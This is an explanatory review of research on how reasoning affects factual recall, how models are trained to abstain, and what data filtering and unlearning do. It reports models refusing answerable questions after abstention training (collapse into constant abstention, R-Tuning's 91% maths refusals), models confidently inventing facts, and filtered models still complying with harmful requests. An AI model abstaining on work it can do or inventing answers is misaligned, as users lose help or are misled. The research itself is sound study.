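How much extra thinking helps with a factual question depends first on whether the model has stored the answer. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped most with stored facts that were hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read Wikipedia pages, but could recall only 63% of those stored facts without reasoning. Reasoning raised recall by about 20 percentage points for facts from these pages, compared with 11 points for facts from popular pages.

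Reasoning also helped with questions that reversed the order in which the source text gave a fact. GPT-5 gained 19 points on these and 12 on questions in the original order. When the models could choose from a list of answers, they generally did no worse on reversed questions, so they had learned the link between the two names but had trouble producing the answer without a list. The researchers compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue.

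Reasoning helps partly because a model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so even meaningless text gives it more computation before it has to answer. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less. On the first set, filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, and more made the results worse.

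The content of the reasoning also affects the answer. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from that chain of thought, removed the one that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. It again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

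As it did with Mylopoulos, the model wrote down related material and used it to reach an answer, but the list of kings was true and helped it answer, while the history of the AAAI award was false. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in each chain. On the first set of questions, chains with no false facts led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of the difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but chains with no false facts still did better than other chains written for the same question.

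*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models reasoned better about trivia questions when explicitly prompted to think step by step. Such a prompt is unnecessary for mathematics or coding. Reinforcement learning on factual questions taught models to use their stored knowledge better, so their weaker default reasoning about facts may come partly from training mainly on other kinds of problem.

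### What longer thinking does

Switching reasoning on can therefore help a great deal, but lengthening it usually doesn't. Zhao and colleagues first compared models with reasoning off and with a short chain of thought, typically a few hundred tokens. These are some of their results on SimpleQA, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Right as a share of attempted questions |
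|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% → 41% | 25% → 15% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% → 22% | 82% → 41% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% → 22% | 29% → 48% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% → 26% | 38% → 46% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% → 3% | 77% → 30% | 5% → 10% |

With reasoning on, GPT-5 became more accurate and made fewer errors. Qwen3-8B correctly answered almost none of the questions with or without reasoning, but it abstained far more often with reasoning on. Reasoning mostly led Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to make more attempts of about the same quality.

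The researchers then lengthened the reasoning of 14 models by raising the effort setting, allowing more tokens, or adding the word "Wait" where a model would have stopped. For most models, accuracy did not consistently improve. One model, o4-mini, wrote more than eight times as many tokens with almost no change in accuracy. The share of SimpleQA questions answered incorrectly rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

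At low effort, GPT-5 mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 41% incorrectly, so 35% of its attempted answers were right. If its accuracy stayed at 22% while its wrong answers rose to 56%, that share fell to about 28%.

When longer thinking led to more errors, almost all the new errors were on questions the model had previously declined (95% for gpt-oss-20b). Two other models, Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, made fewer errors when they thought longer, but around 90% of the errors they avoided became abstentions and only around 10% became correct answers. In both cases, longer thinking mainly changed how willing the models were to answer.

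A theorem explains why accuracy can't keep rising. A chain of thought comes entirely from the question and the model's weights. It therefore can't contain more information about the correct answer than they do:

I(correct answer; final answer) ≤ I(correct answer; model)

Here I is the *mutual information* for a given question, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If the weights hold no information about an arbitrary fact, such as an unlisted birthday, the model can't do better than chance, however long its chain of thought is.

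The theorem does not rule out deriving a fact the model hasn't stored. A model that has stored the boiling points of decane and dodecane has some information about undecane's, and it can extract that information by thinking. Zhao and colleagues give a simpler example, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to work out who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model worked out only the hypothetical birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it reached 1968, the year she would have turned ten, and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

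New information can also come from outside the model. GPT-5 mini attempted hard research questions with and without a search tool. With search, longer thinking raised its accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut wrong answers from 17% to 8%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

### Does confidence rise when accuracy does not?

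Indirect evidence suggests that models often become more confident as they think for longer. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure, so an attempt is a rough sign of confidence. Several models attempted more questions as they thought for longer, without getting more of them right. The wording of the published chains also grows more certain. But the researchers didn't ask the models to state their confidence as a percentage, so the results don't measure calibration directly.

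The token limit also explains some of the extra attempts. With a limit of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash was cut off partway through its reasoning about the Florida bond, and then abstained. With 512 tokens, it finished reasoning and gave its false answer. The abstention may have reflected an unfinished search more than a sound judgement that the model lacked the fact.

Spending the extra computation on separate attempts works better than spending it on one longer chain. Taking the most common of up to 15 answers to a question reduced wrong answers for all five models tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Most of the reduction again came from abstaining, and accuracy seldom rose. This is probably because separate chains can't build on one another's inventions. A model that makes up a year in one attempt may make up a different one in the next, but within a single long chain it can keep confirming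 the year it started with.

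## Can a model be trained to abstain only when it should?

Training can teach a model to abstain on many of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, sometimes with little loss of right answers. No method yet makes a model abstain on only those questions, and a badly chosen reward can make it abstain on everything. What the model learns also carries over unevenly to new subjects, and none of the studies described here tested a model on a subject entirely missing from its pretraining.

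### Three-way rewards

The simplest method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards plus a penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. By the break-even rule, the larger λ is, the more confident a model should be before it answers.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt has little effect on how often models abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models with prompts that set a penalty of 1 to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of the questions wrong.

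The researchers then used six different penalties to train copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, it abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, and very few of its answers were wrong. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

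The copy with a penalty of 10 nearly ended up the same way. Around step 80 of training, it abstained even on easy puzzles 97% of the time, but by step 300 that rate had fallen to 10%.

The researchers also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition maths. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the others, give the score per 100 questions if each error costs 1 point or 10:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 10 |
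|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers while losing only one right answer per hundred questions. A penalty of 10 removed a few more errors but lost about 26 right answers per hundred, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful.

A developer who wants several levels of caution currently needs several models. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with varying penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt, its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties. The rates of the separately trained models differed by 34 points.

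Many of the abstentions were also unnecessary. The researchers gave the model trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 attempts at each puzzle, stopping once it gave an answer. Its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so it could solve about four in five of the abandoned puzzles on a later attempt.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, applied a penalty of 1 to factual questions. They used GRPO, the common training method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. The table shows average results on four sets of questions, with no documents or search engine to help:

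| Model | Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| | right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| | three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| | right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| | three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% |

For Llama, the three-way reward removed more than half of the wrong answers and hardly any right ones. Qwen lost about a fifth of its right answers. Ordinary training would have increased the number of right answers from both models, so comparing with the untrained models understates how many right answers are lost to abstention.

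Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, this time giving Llama documents to consult. With a reward of −0.5, Llama abstained 15% of the time and answered wrongly 27% of the time. With a reward of zero, the figures were 24% and 19%, and with +0.5 they were 34% and 16%. The researchers prefer zero because it gave the highest score, but they calculated that score as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This counts an abstention as zero, so the comparison favours that setting.

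With a penalty of 1, the break-even point is 50% for every question. *TIAR* (2026) criticises this as too rigid and proposes a reward for abstaining that falls from 1 when all of the model's attempts at a question fail to −1 when they all succeed. This reward is zero at a success rate of 50%, where the expected reward for answering is also zero, so the break-even point doesn't move. The new reward only strengthens the incentive to abstain on questions that are clearly too hard and to answer those that are clearly easy.

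### Scoring the model's stated confidence

Developers can instead train a model to answer every question and state how confident it is. Whoever runs the model can then withhold any answer below a chosen confidence, and can change that threshold without retraining. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a measure of forecasting error introduced in 1950 for weather prediction.

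Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p, because the term (q − p)² is then zero. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while 0.9 earns 0.27 and 1 earns 0.20. This makes the reward a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that honest confidence gives the best expected score. An honest model earns p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

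The reward needs both the point for a right answer and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Some other proper scoring rules fail even with the point added, such as the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors without limit. Under that rule, an honest model with a 20% chance of being right would average about 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

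Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires information from two paragraphs. In equal shares of the questions, they removed neither paragraph, one or both. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

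| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA gap | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| With Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The Brier score nearly eliminated the gap on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other sets it halved the gap to 21 points, which is still a large error. A threshold also works only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. On the other sets, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so a threshold that removed most of the wrong answers would also remove many right ones.

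Mohamadi and colleagues compared models trained with their three-way reward to a similar confidence-trained model on competition maths. Both approaches did equally well when errors weren't penalised, and the three-way reward did better when they were, especially when the penalty was large. But that advantage came from training a separate model for each penalty.

### Collapse into constant abstention

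A model can avoid every penalty for wrong answers by never answering. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers on Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google. Accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes (the amount of data used for each update). At the smallest, 64, the model quickly came to abstain on every question and stopped learning.

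The cause is how GRPO compares attempts. Suppose a model answers wrongly in 12 of 16 attempts and abstains in the other four. The average reward is −0.75, so each abstention is 0.75 above average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below, and training makes abstention more likely. That is the right result for this question, but early in training, groups like this one far outnumbered groups in which a right answer made abstention less likely, so the model also learned to abstain on questions it could answer. Once the model abstains in all 16 attempts, every reward is zero, so no attempt is above average and training has nothing to reinforce.

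Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse why a model rarely recovers. If a is the probability that the model answers, the training signal that changes this probability is proportional to

a × (1 − a)

This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should pull a model that has stopped answering back towards answering. The researchers prove that this pull contains the same factor, so it fades at the same rate. As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the collapse can look like improvement on a training chart.

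Their theory predicts collapse when answering everything would lose points on average and the same part of the model controls whether it answers easy and hard questions. Training on the hard questions then makes the model abstain on the easy ones too. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten updates. Yet when they forced the model to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time. In a control run without the rewards from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 100%.

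A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, but began answering again after more than 6,000. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often larger models recover.

GRPO can also distort the penalty for wrong answers. Many versions divide each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If 15 attempts abstain and one answers wrongly, the wrong answer ends up √15, or about 3.9, standard deviations below average whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, a developer who sets a penalty of 9 to require 90% confidence is in effect requiring only 50%.

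Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and the developer applies a threshold to that confidence afterwards. They also give correctness more weight than the Brier score. With equal weights, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct earns p² on average. This barely rises when p is close to zero, so the model has little incentive to improve on its hardest questions.

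With this method, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers measured confidence by probing the model's internal activity, so the result doesn't show that the model could state its confidence in words. Ordinary training may also be less fragile than their setup, because they built the question mixture to meet the conditions for collapse and made the model's first word a choice between answering and refusing. Wei and colleagues used a three-way reward without collapse, perhaps because their questions were easier overall.

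### KARL: adjusting the reward to what the model can answer

Gao and colleagues keep abstention in training but change its reward from question to question. Their method, KARL, has the model attempt each question several times and checks whether any attempt succeeded:

| Attempts at the question | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None right | | +1 | −1 |

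The check is repeated throughout training, so the estimate of what the model knows stays current as the model changes. Wei and colleagues had tried a fixed version, which sampled 256 answers to each question before training and rewarded abstention if all were wrong. It did slightly worse than their plain three-way reward.

KARL avoids the collapse by training in two stages. In the first, half the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and the other half use the rewards in the table above. Under the right-or-wrong reward, abstentions and errors both earn zero, so a group containing only abstentions and errors has no effect on training. In the second stage, all the questions use the table's rewards. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model never abstained again, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

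The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, and a larger Llama model judged the answers. These are Llama's results on new questions from the same source and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions:

| Training | Natural Questions: right / abstained / wrong | BioASQ: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 |
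| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 66.0 / 0.0 / 34.0 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 |

KARL cut wrong answers on Natural Questions by 38.6 percentage points compared with the untrained model and raised right answers by 4 points. It produced many more right answers than training with the three-way reward did, but also more wrong ones.

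Whether KARL or the three-way reward is better depends on the penalty for errors. With a 1-point penalty per error, KARL scores 26 points per hundred Natural Questions and the three-way reward scores 23. With a 3-point penalty, KARL scores −7 and the three-way reward about 0. For Qwen, the three-way reward scores higher on Natural Questions even with a 1-point penalty, 7 to 2. KARL ranks first on Natural Questions for both models on a combined reliability score, which is lower for models that abstain on most questions.

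KARL's test of knowledge is also easy to pass. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each attempt will succeed at least once in 83% of groups of eight attempts. In those groups, KARL treats an abstention as badly as a wrong answer, although a user would usually prefer the abstention.

### REIN: checking a draft before answering

REIN, the method of Huang and colleagues, is meant to treat reasoning slips and knowledge gaps differently. The model reasons its way to a draft answer, writes a short reflection on whether the draft is reliable, and then gives a final answer or abstains. The reflection earns 1 if it judges the draft correctly and loses 1 if it doesn't. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and as in KARL, abstaining earns a reward if all of them fail and a penalty if any succeeds.

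The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, first on examples of the format and then with GRPO on school maths. They compared REIN with prompting, a three-way reward, a method that trains models on examples of "I don't know", and a version of REIN without the abstention reward. For Qwen, the last comparison gives:

| Test | Reflection only: right / wrong | REIN: right / abstained / wrong |
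|---|---|---|
| School maths | 85.2 / 14.8 | 85.0 / 6.2 / 8.8 |
| Competition maths | 51.2 / 48.8 | 50.9 / 16.5 / 32.6 |
| Commonsense yes-or-no questions | 70.3 / 29.7 | 69.2 / 9.2 / 21.6 |
| School science | 82.1 / 17.9 | 80.9 / 6.5 / 12.6 |

Abstention replaced a substantial share of the errors and at most about one right answer per hundred. Llama lost slightly more right answers, up to 2.6 per hundred on school science. The paper's headline reduction of 58–72% refers instead to the share of wrong drafts that the reflection approved.

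There is little evidence that reflection repairs reasoning errors. On school maths, adding reflection to otherwise identical training raised accuracy only from 84.6% to 85.2%. Three rounds of reflection and correction lowered REIN's accuracy from 85.0% to 77.9%, because the model became underconfident in its own work. Reflection did make the model better at recognising a bad draft, which is useful for deciding when to abstain.

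To check whether the abstentions were justified, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question and counted the question as beyond the model if all 64 were wrong. Between 78% and 83% of Qwen's abstentions were on such questions, and the rest were on questions it could sometimes answer. Qwen abstained on 66–73% of the questions that were beyond it and tried to answer the others.

Those figures imply that only about 7% of the competition maths questions were ones the model could not solve but answered anyway. It got nearly 33% of all the questions wrong, so most of its remaining errors were on problems it could sometimes solve, where REIN penalises abstention.

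### Abstain-R1: explaining what is missing

A bare "I don't know" doesn't help someone who could supply the missing information. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) therefore rewards a model for saying what is missing. If a problem asks for x² + y but never defines y, the model should abstain and point out that y is undefined.

Their starting model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It first imitated 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3, and then trained with GRPO on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

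| Question | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | | 0.3, or 1 with a correct explanation | 0 |

A small language model decided whether each explanation matched a reference. The final tests, on about 2,900 questions, used a stronger judge, OpenAI's o4-mini:

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable | Abstained and explained correctly | Right on answerable | Abstained on answerable |
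|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Original with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 23.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained without the penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 63.8% | 46.1% | 36.2% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 78.6% | 8.5% |

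Abstain-R1 recognised and explained more of the unanswerable questions than the far larger DeepSeek-R1. But putting five examples in the prompt achieved most of the gain without any training. Abstain-R1 also abstained on a fifth of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions was about 10 percentage points lower than that of the version trained without unanswerable questions.

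Abstain-R1 trains a model to notice defects in a question rather than gaps in its own memory. Its reward makes the method a poor fit for facts that the model never learned. If a question has an answer, a wrong guess earns 0 and an abstention loses 1, so a model asked for a real person's unlisted birthday would do best to invent a date.

### Does abstention carry over to new subjects?

Some abstention training transfers well. Training Llama with KARL on only general questions cut its wrong answers on biomedical questions from 43.9% to 9.5% without lowering accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues found the same trade-off between caution and errors on a medical exam they had not used in training, but they had trained the model on other medical questions.

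Other training makes models abstain on questions they could answer. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which trains a model to imitate the reply "I don't know" on questions it previously got wrong. After this training on factual questions, Llama abstained on 91% of school maths problems and got 2% right, down from 83% before the training. Llama trained with the three-way reward got 85% right and abstained on 3%, so the drop came from the training method rather than the change of subject alone.

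*You Only Pass Once* (2026) reports that using a probe to decide when a model should abstain can lead to too much or too little abstention. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on one set of questions abstained on 91% and 70% of the answerable questions in two other sets. A probe trained on a different set abstained on only 8% of the new questions that lacked sufficient information. Probes on a 7-billion-parameter model transferred better, but one still did slightly worse than a prompt that gave the model the option to abstain.

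*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about when things happened and found that the skill was hard to transfer to other kinds of question. Reinforcement learning also made the models overconfident. *GRACE* (2026) had more encouraging results, as its models lost an average of only 2 percentage points in accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. But they judged whether documents in the prompt contained enough evidence, which doesn't require identifying the limits of their stored knowledge.

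### A subject missing from pretraining

All the models in these experiments had broad pretraining, and the researchers looked for gaps in their knowledge one question at a time. Even on BioASQ, Llama answered 56% of the questions correctly before any abstention training. The results show that a model can learn to abstain on the harder questions in subjects it partly knows, but not what it would do if it had learned almost nothing about a subject.

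Abstaining correctly could be easier on a subject that is new to the model, because the model would have few partly learned facts to build an answer on. It could also be harder, because the model may have learned to abstain by recognising signs of difficulty in familiar subjects, and those signs may be absent from a new one.

Adding questions from the missing subject to the abstention training would not show whether a model can learn to abstain only when it should. Rewarding right answers would reinforce lucky guesses, gradually teaching the model facts that the filtering had kept out. Rewarding only abstention could teach the model to refuse whenever the subject came up, rather than to recognise that it lacks a fact.

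A better test would compare two models that differ only in whether their pretraining included a harmless subject, such as the history of one small country. Researchers would give both models the same abstention training on other subjects, then count how often each abstained or invented an answer when asked about that country's history.

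## When a subject has been filtered out of the training data, does the model abstain or invent?

The limited evidence suggests that a model will usually invent answers about a subject missing from its training text, unless its developers also train it to decline. The main study of filtering hazardous knowledge didn't test this, because its questions gave the models no way to abstain. In smaller experiments with open-ended questions, models did make up answers, but none of these experiments tested a filtered model after training it to reason. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the developers of leading models increasingly filter their training data, which makes this missing test more important.

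### What the filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several language models from scratch, with and without their filter for biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, including a final phase of 50 billion with more scientific papers and worked questions.

A language model picked the 6,178 technical terms in the filter's blocklist from about 15,000 research papers. The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase and 9% in the final phase. The weak filter added the classifier in the final phase only, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 5%.

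Both filters also removed a good deal of harmless text, often news about the economic effects of Covid. One discarded article was about oil prices. The filtered models still did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology.

### What near-chance scores can show

The researchers measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover biology that is related to biological threats but not dangerous in itself, so they serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each has four options, so random guessing should score 25%. But always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can score well above chance on the original test without knowing any of the biology.

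The researchers corrected for this in two ways. They showed three other language models only the answer options, without the questions, and these models still chose correctly 50–55% of the time. The researchers then set aside the 405 questions that all three models got right, which left 868 that were harder to guess.

The other correction was a *cloze* test, which never shows the model the options together. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted it for the answer's length, and counted the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that make sense only when the options are shown together, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer.

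| Model | Easily guessed questions | Remaining 868 questions | Cloze test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73% | 43% | 36% |
| Weak filter | 57% | 34% | about 25% |
| Strong filter | 49% | 35% | about 25% |

Only the cloze scores fell to chance. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, the unfiltered model, which scored 43%, knew about 24% of the answers, and the filtered model, which scored 34%, knew about 12%. Some of that 12% may still be guesswork, since a question stayed in the test if even one of the three models failed to guess it.

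Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format doesn't seem to explain the filtered models' low scores. When the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both gained about 2 points, so the gap between them remained.

The scores are therefore good evidence that knowledge is missing, but they don't show what a model would do when asked an open question. To take a harmless example, beekeepers leave a gap of roughly 6 to 9 millimetres, called the *bee space*, between the parts of a hive, because bees fill smaller gaps with resin and larger ones with comb. A cloze test might compare the probabilities a model assigns to "8 millimetres", "2 centimetres", "5 centimetres" and "10 centimetres". A model that knew nothing about beekeeping would choose correctly about a quarter of the time. Its score would be the same whether it would have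 answered an open question with "I don't know" or a confident "4 centimetres", because the test considers only the four listed answers.

The models also had no formal instruction tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to respond to users, although they had seen many questions with answers. Even if the researchers had asked open questions, the replies would have shown how a pretrained model continues a text, which is a poor guide to how a finished product would behave.

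### Teaching false facts instead

The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the benchmark's collection of about 24,000 hazard-related papers in two ways. In one version, it swapped numbers, names and technical terms for wrong ones that a non-expert would probably not notice. In the other, it replaced the content so thoroughly with school-level cell biology that the result was partly nonsense. The researchers then mixed these documents into the final phase of pretraining.

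The researchers found no compelling gain from adding false documents over filtering alone. When they later trained the models on real papers about the removed subject, the models learned it slightly more slowly, but only on the multiple-choice test. On the other measures, the false documents often raised the models' scores.

This surprised the researchers, since false statements shouldn't teach a model true ones. They suggest the documents made the models more familiar with the language of biology, which helped them exploit clues in the wording of the answers. They also suspect the false information was too inconsistent for the models to learn, because Claude had rewritten each document separately. For example, if one rewritten article gave the bee space as 2 centimetres and another gave it as 5, a model would learn beekeeping vocabulary without learning a particular wrong number.

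Even a successful version would not have shown whether filtered models invent answers, because a model that repeats a false figure it has learned is recalling it rather than making it up.

The researchers used the "Incompetent Compliance" prompt in the paper's appendix to produce training data, not to measure invention. It told Claude to rewrite harmful replies so that they were plausible but wrong. The researchers trained separate 1.7-billion-parameter chat models on the rewritten replies and used a different prompt to grade how those models responded to harmful requests. One of these models had learned from text that its developers had filtered to remove toxic and harmful material, but not a scientific subject.

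Filtering did little to protect that chat model against attempts to make it comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not *propensities*, such as a readiness to attempt whatever the user asks. If so, a model trained without a subject may still try to answer questions about it, and would then have to make up the details. This is an inference from their hypothesis, which they did not test on open questions about the missing subject.

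### Open questions about missing medicine

The closest experiment used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 1.8 billion parameters and compared ways of filtering out medical text. One method removed whole documents. Two others targeted only the medical words and phrases within documents. One of these left the words in the text but didn't train the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a blank marker.

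All three filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. The researchers then trained them as chat assistants, asked them health questions that people commonly search for, and had a language model judge the answers. Answers from the models whose training data had individual words removed were about ten times less correct and about four times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model's. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect.

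The paper prints replies to five randomly chosen questions. None of the 15 replies from the three filtered models contains an admission of ignorance. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three models gave temperatures, such as below 40°F for a cold. They had lost the illness sense of "cold" but kept the sense of low temperature. Asked about lung cancer, a model trained with individual words filtered out recommended "regular lung cleaning".

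The model whose training data had whole documents removed produced some of the most believable errors. It described diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, as a rare disorder of the pancreas that affects about 1 in 1,000 people. It had presumably learned enough medical language from the remaining text to sound informed. The models trained on less medical text were more likely to ramble or repeat themselves. If this pattern holds generally, a filter that misses some of a subject may lead to more convincing inventions than a thorough one, but five questions are too few to establish it.

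They are also too few to show that filtered models never abstain. If a model abstained on one question in ten, 15 independent replies would still contain no abstentions about 20% of the time. The unfiltered model didn't abstain on any of the five questions either, so the chat training may not have taught the models to say "I don't know". Larger models would probably write more fluently and might also recognise more often that they lack the answer.

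Rathi and Radford next trained each model to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested it on new questions of both kinds. The model whose training text contained blanks refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. It did better on ordinary questions when they trained it to refuse with a single marker instead of a sentence.

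Their explanation is that the model only has to distinguish the kind of text it has learned from the kind it hasn't. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity support this. They separated medical from non-medical words almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease in small models whose training data had individual words filtered out.

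A model might therefore learn to decline everything about a missing subject without being able to tell which parts are missing. That may be enough for a dangerous subject, but it would also make the model decline harmless questions it could answer from general science. The poor result for document removal is particularly relevant to the biology models because O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents.

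### Models that lose a subject after training

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call *unlearning*. Unlearning differs from filtering because the model learned the subject first, and the removal may leave traces or damage other abilities. But researchers have asked unlearned models many more open-ended questions than filtered ones.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, turned the WMDP-Bio questions into open ones and gave them to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They counted how often a model refused or expressed uncertainty, and then asked a follow-up question to see whether it would decline again. RMU and BLUR are two unlearning methods that scramble the model's internal representation of the unwanted subject:

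| Model | Declined at first | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

RMU removed much of the targeted knowledge, but the model declined to answer no more often than before. In one example, it made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks.

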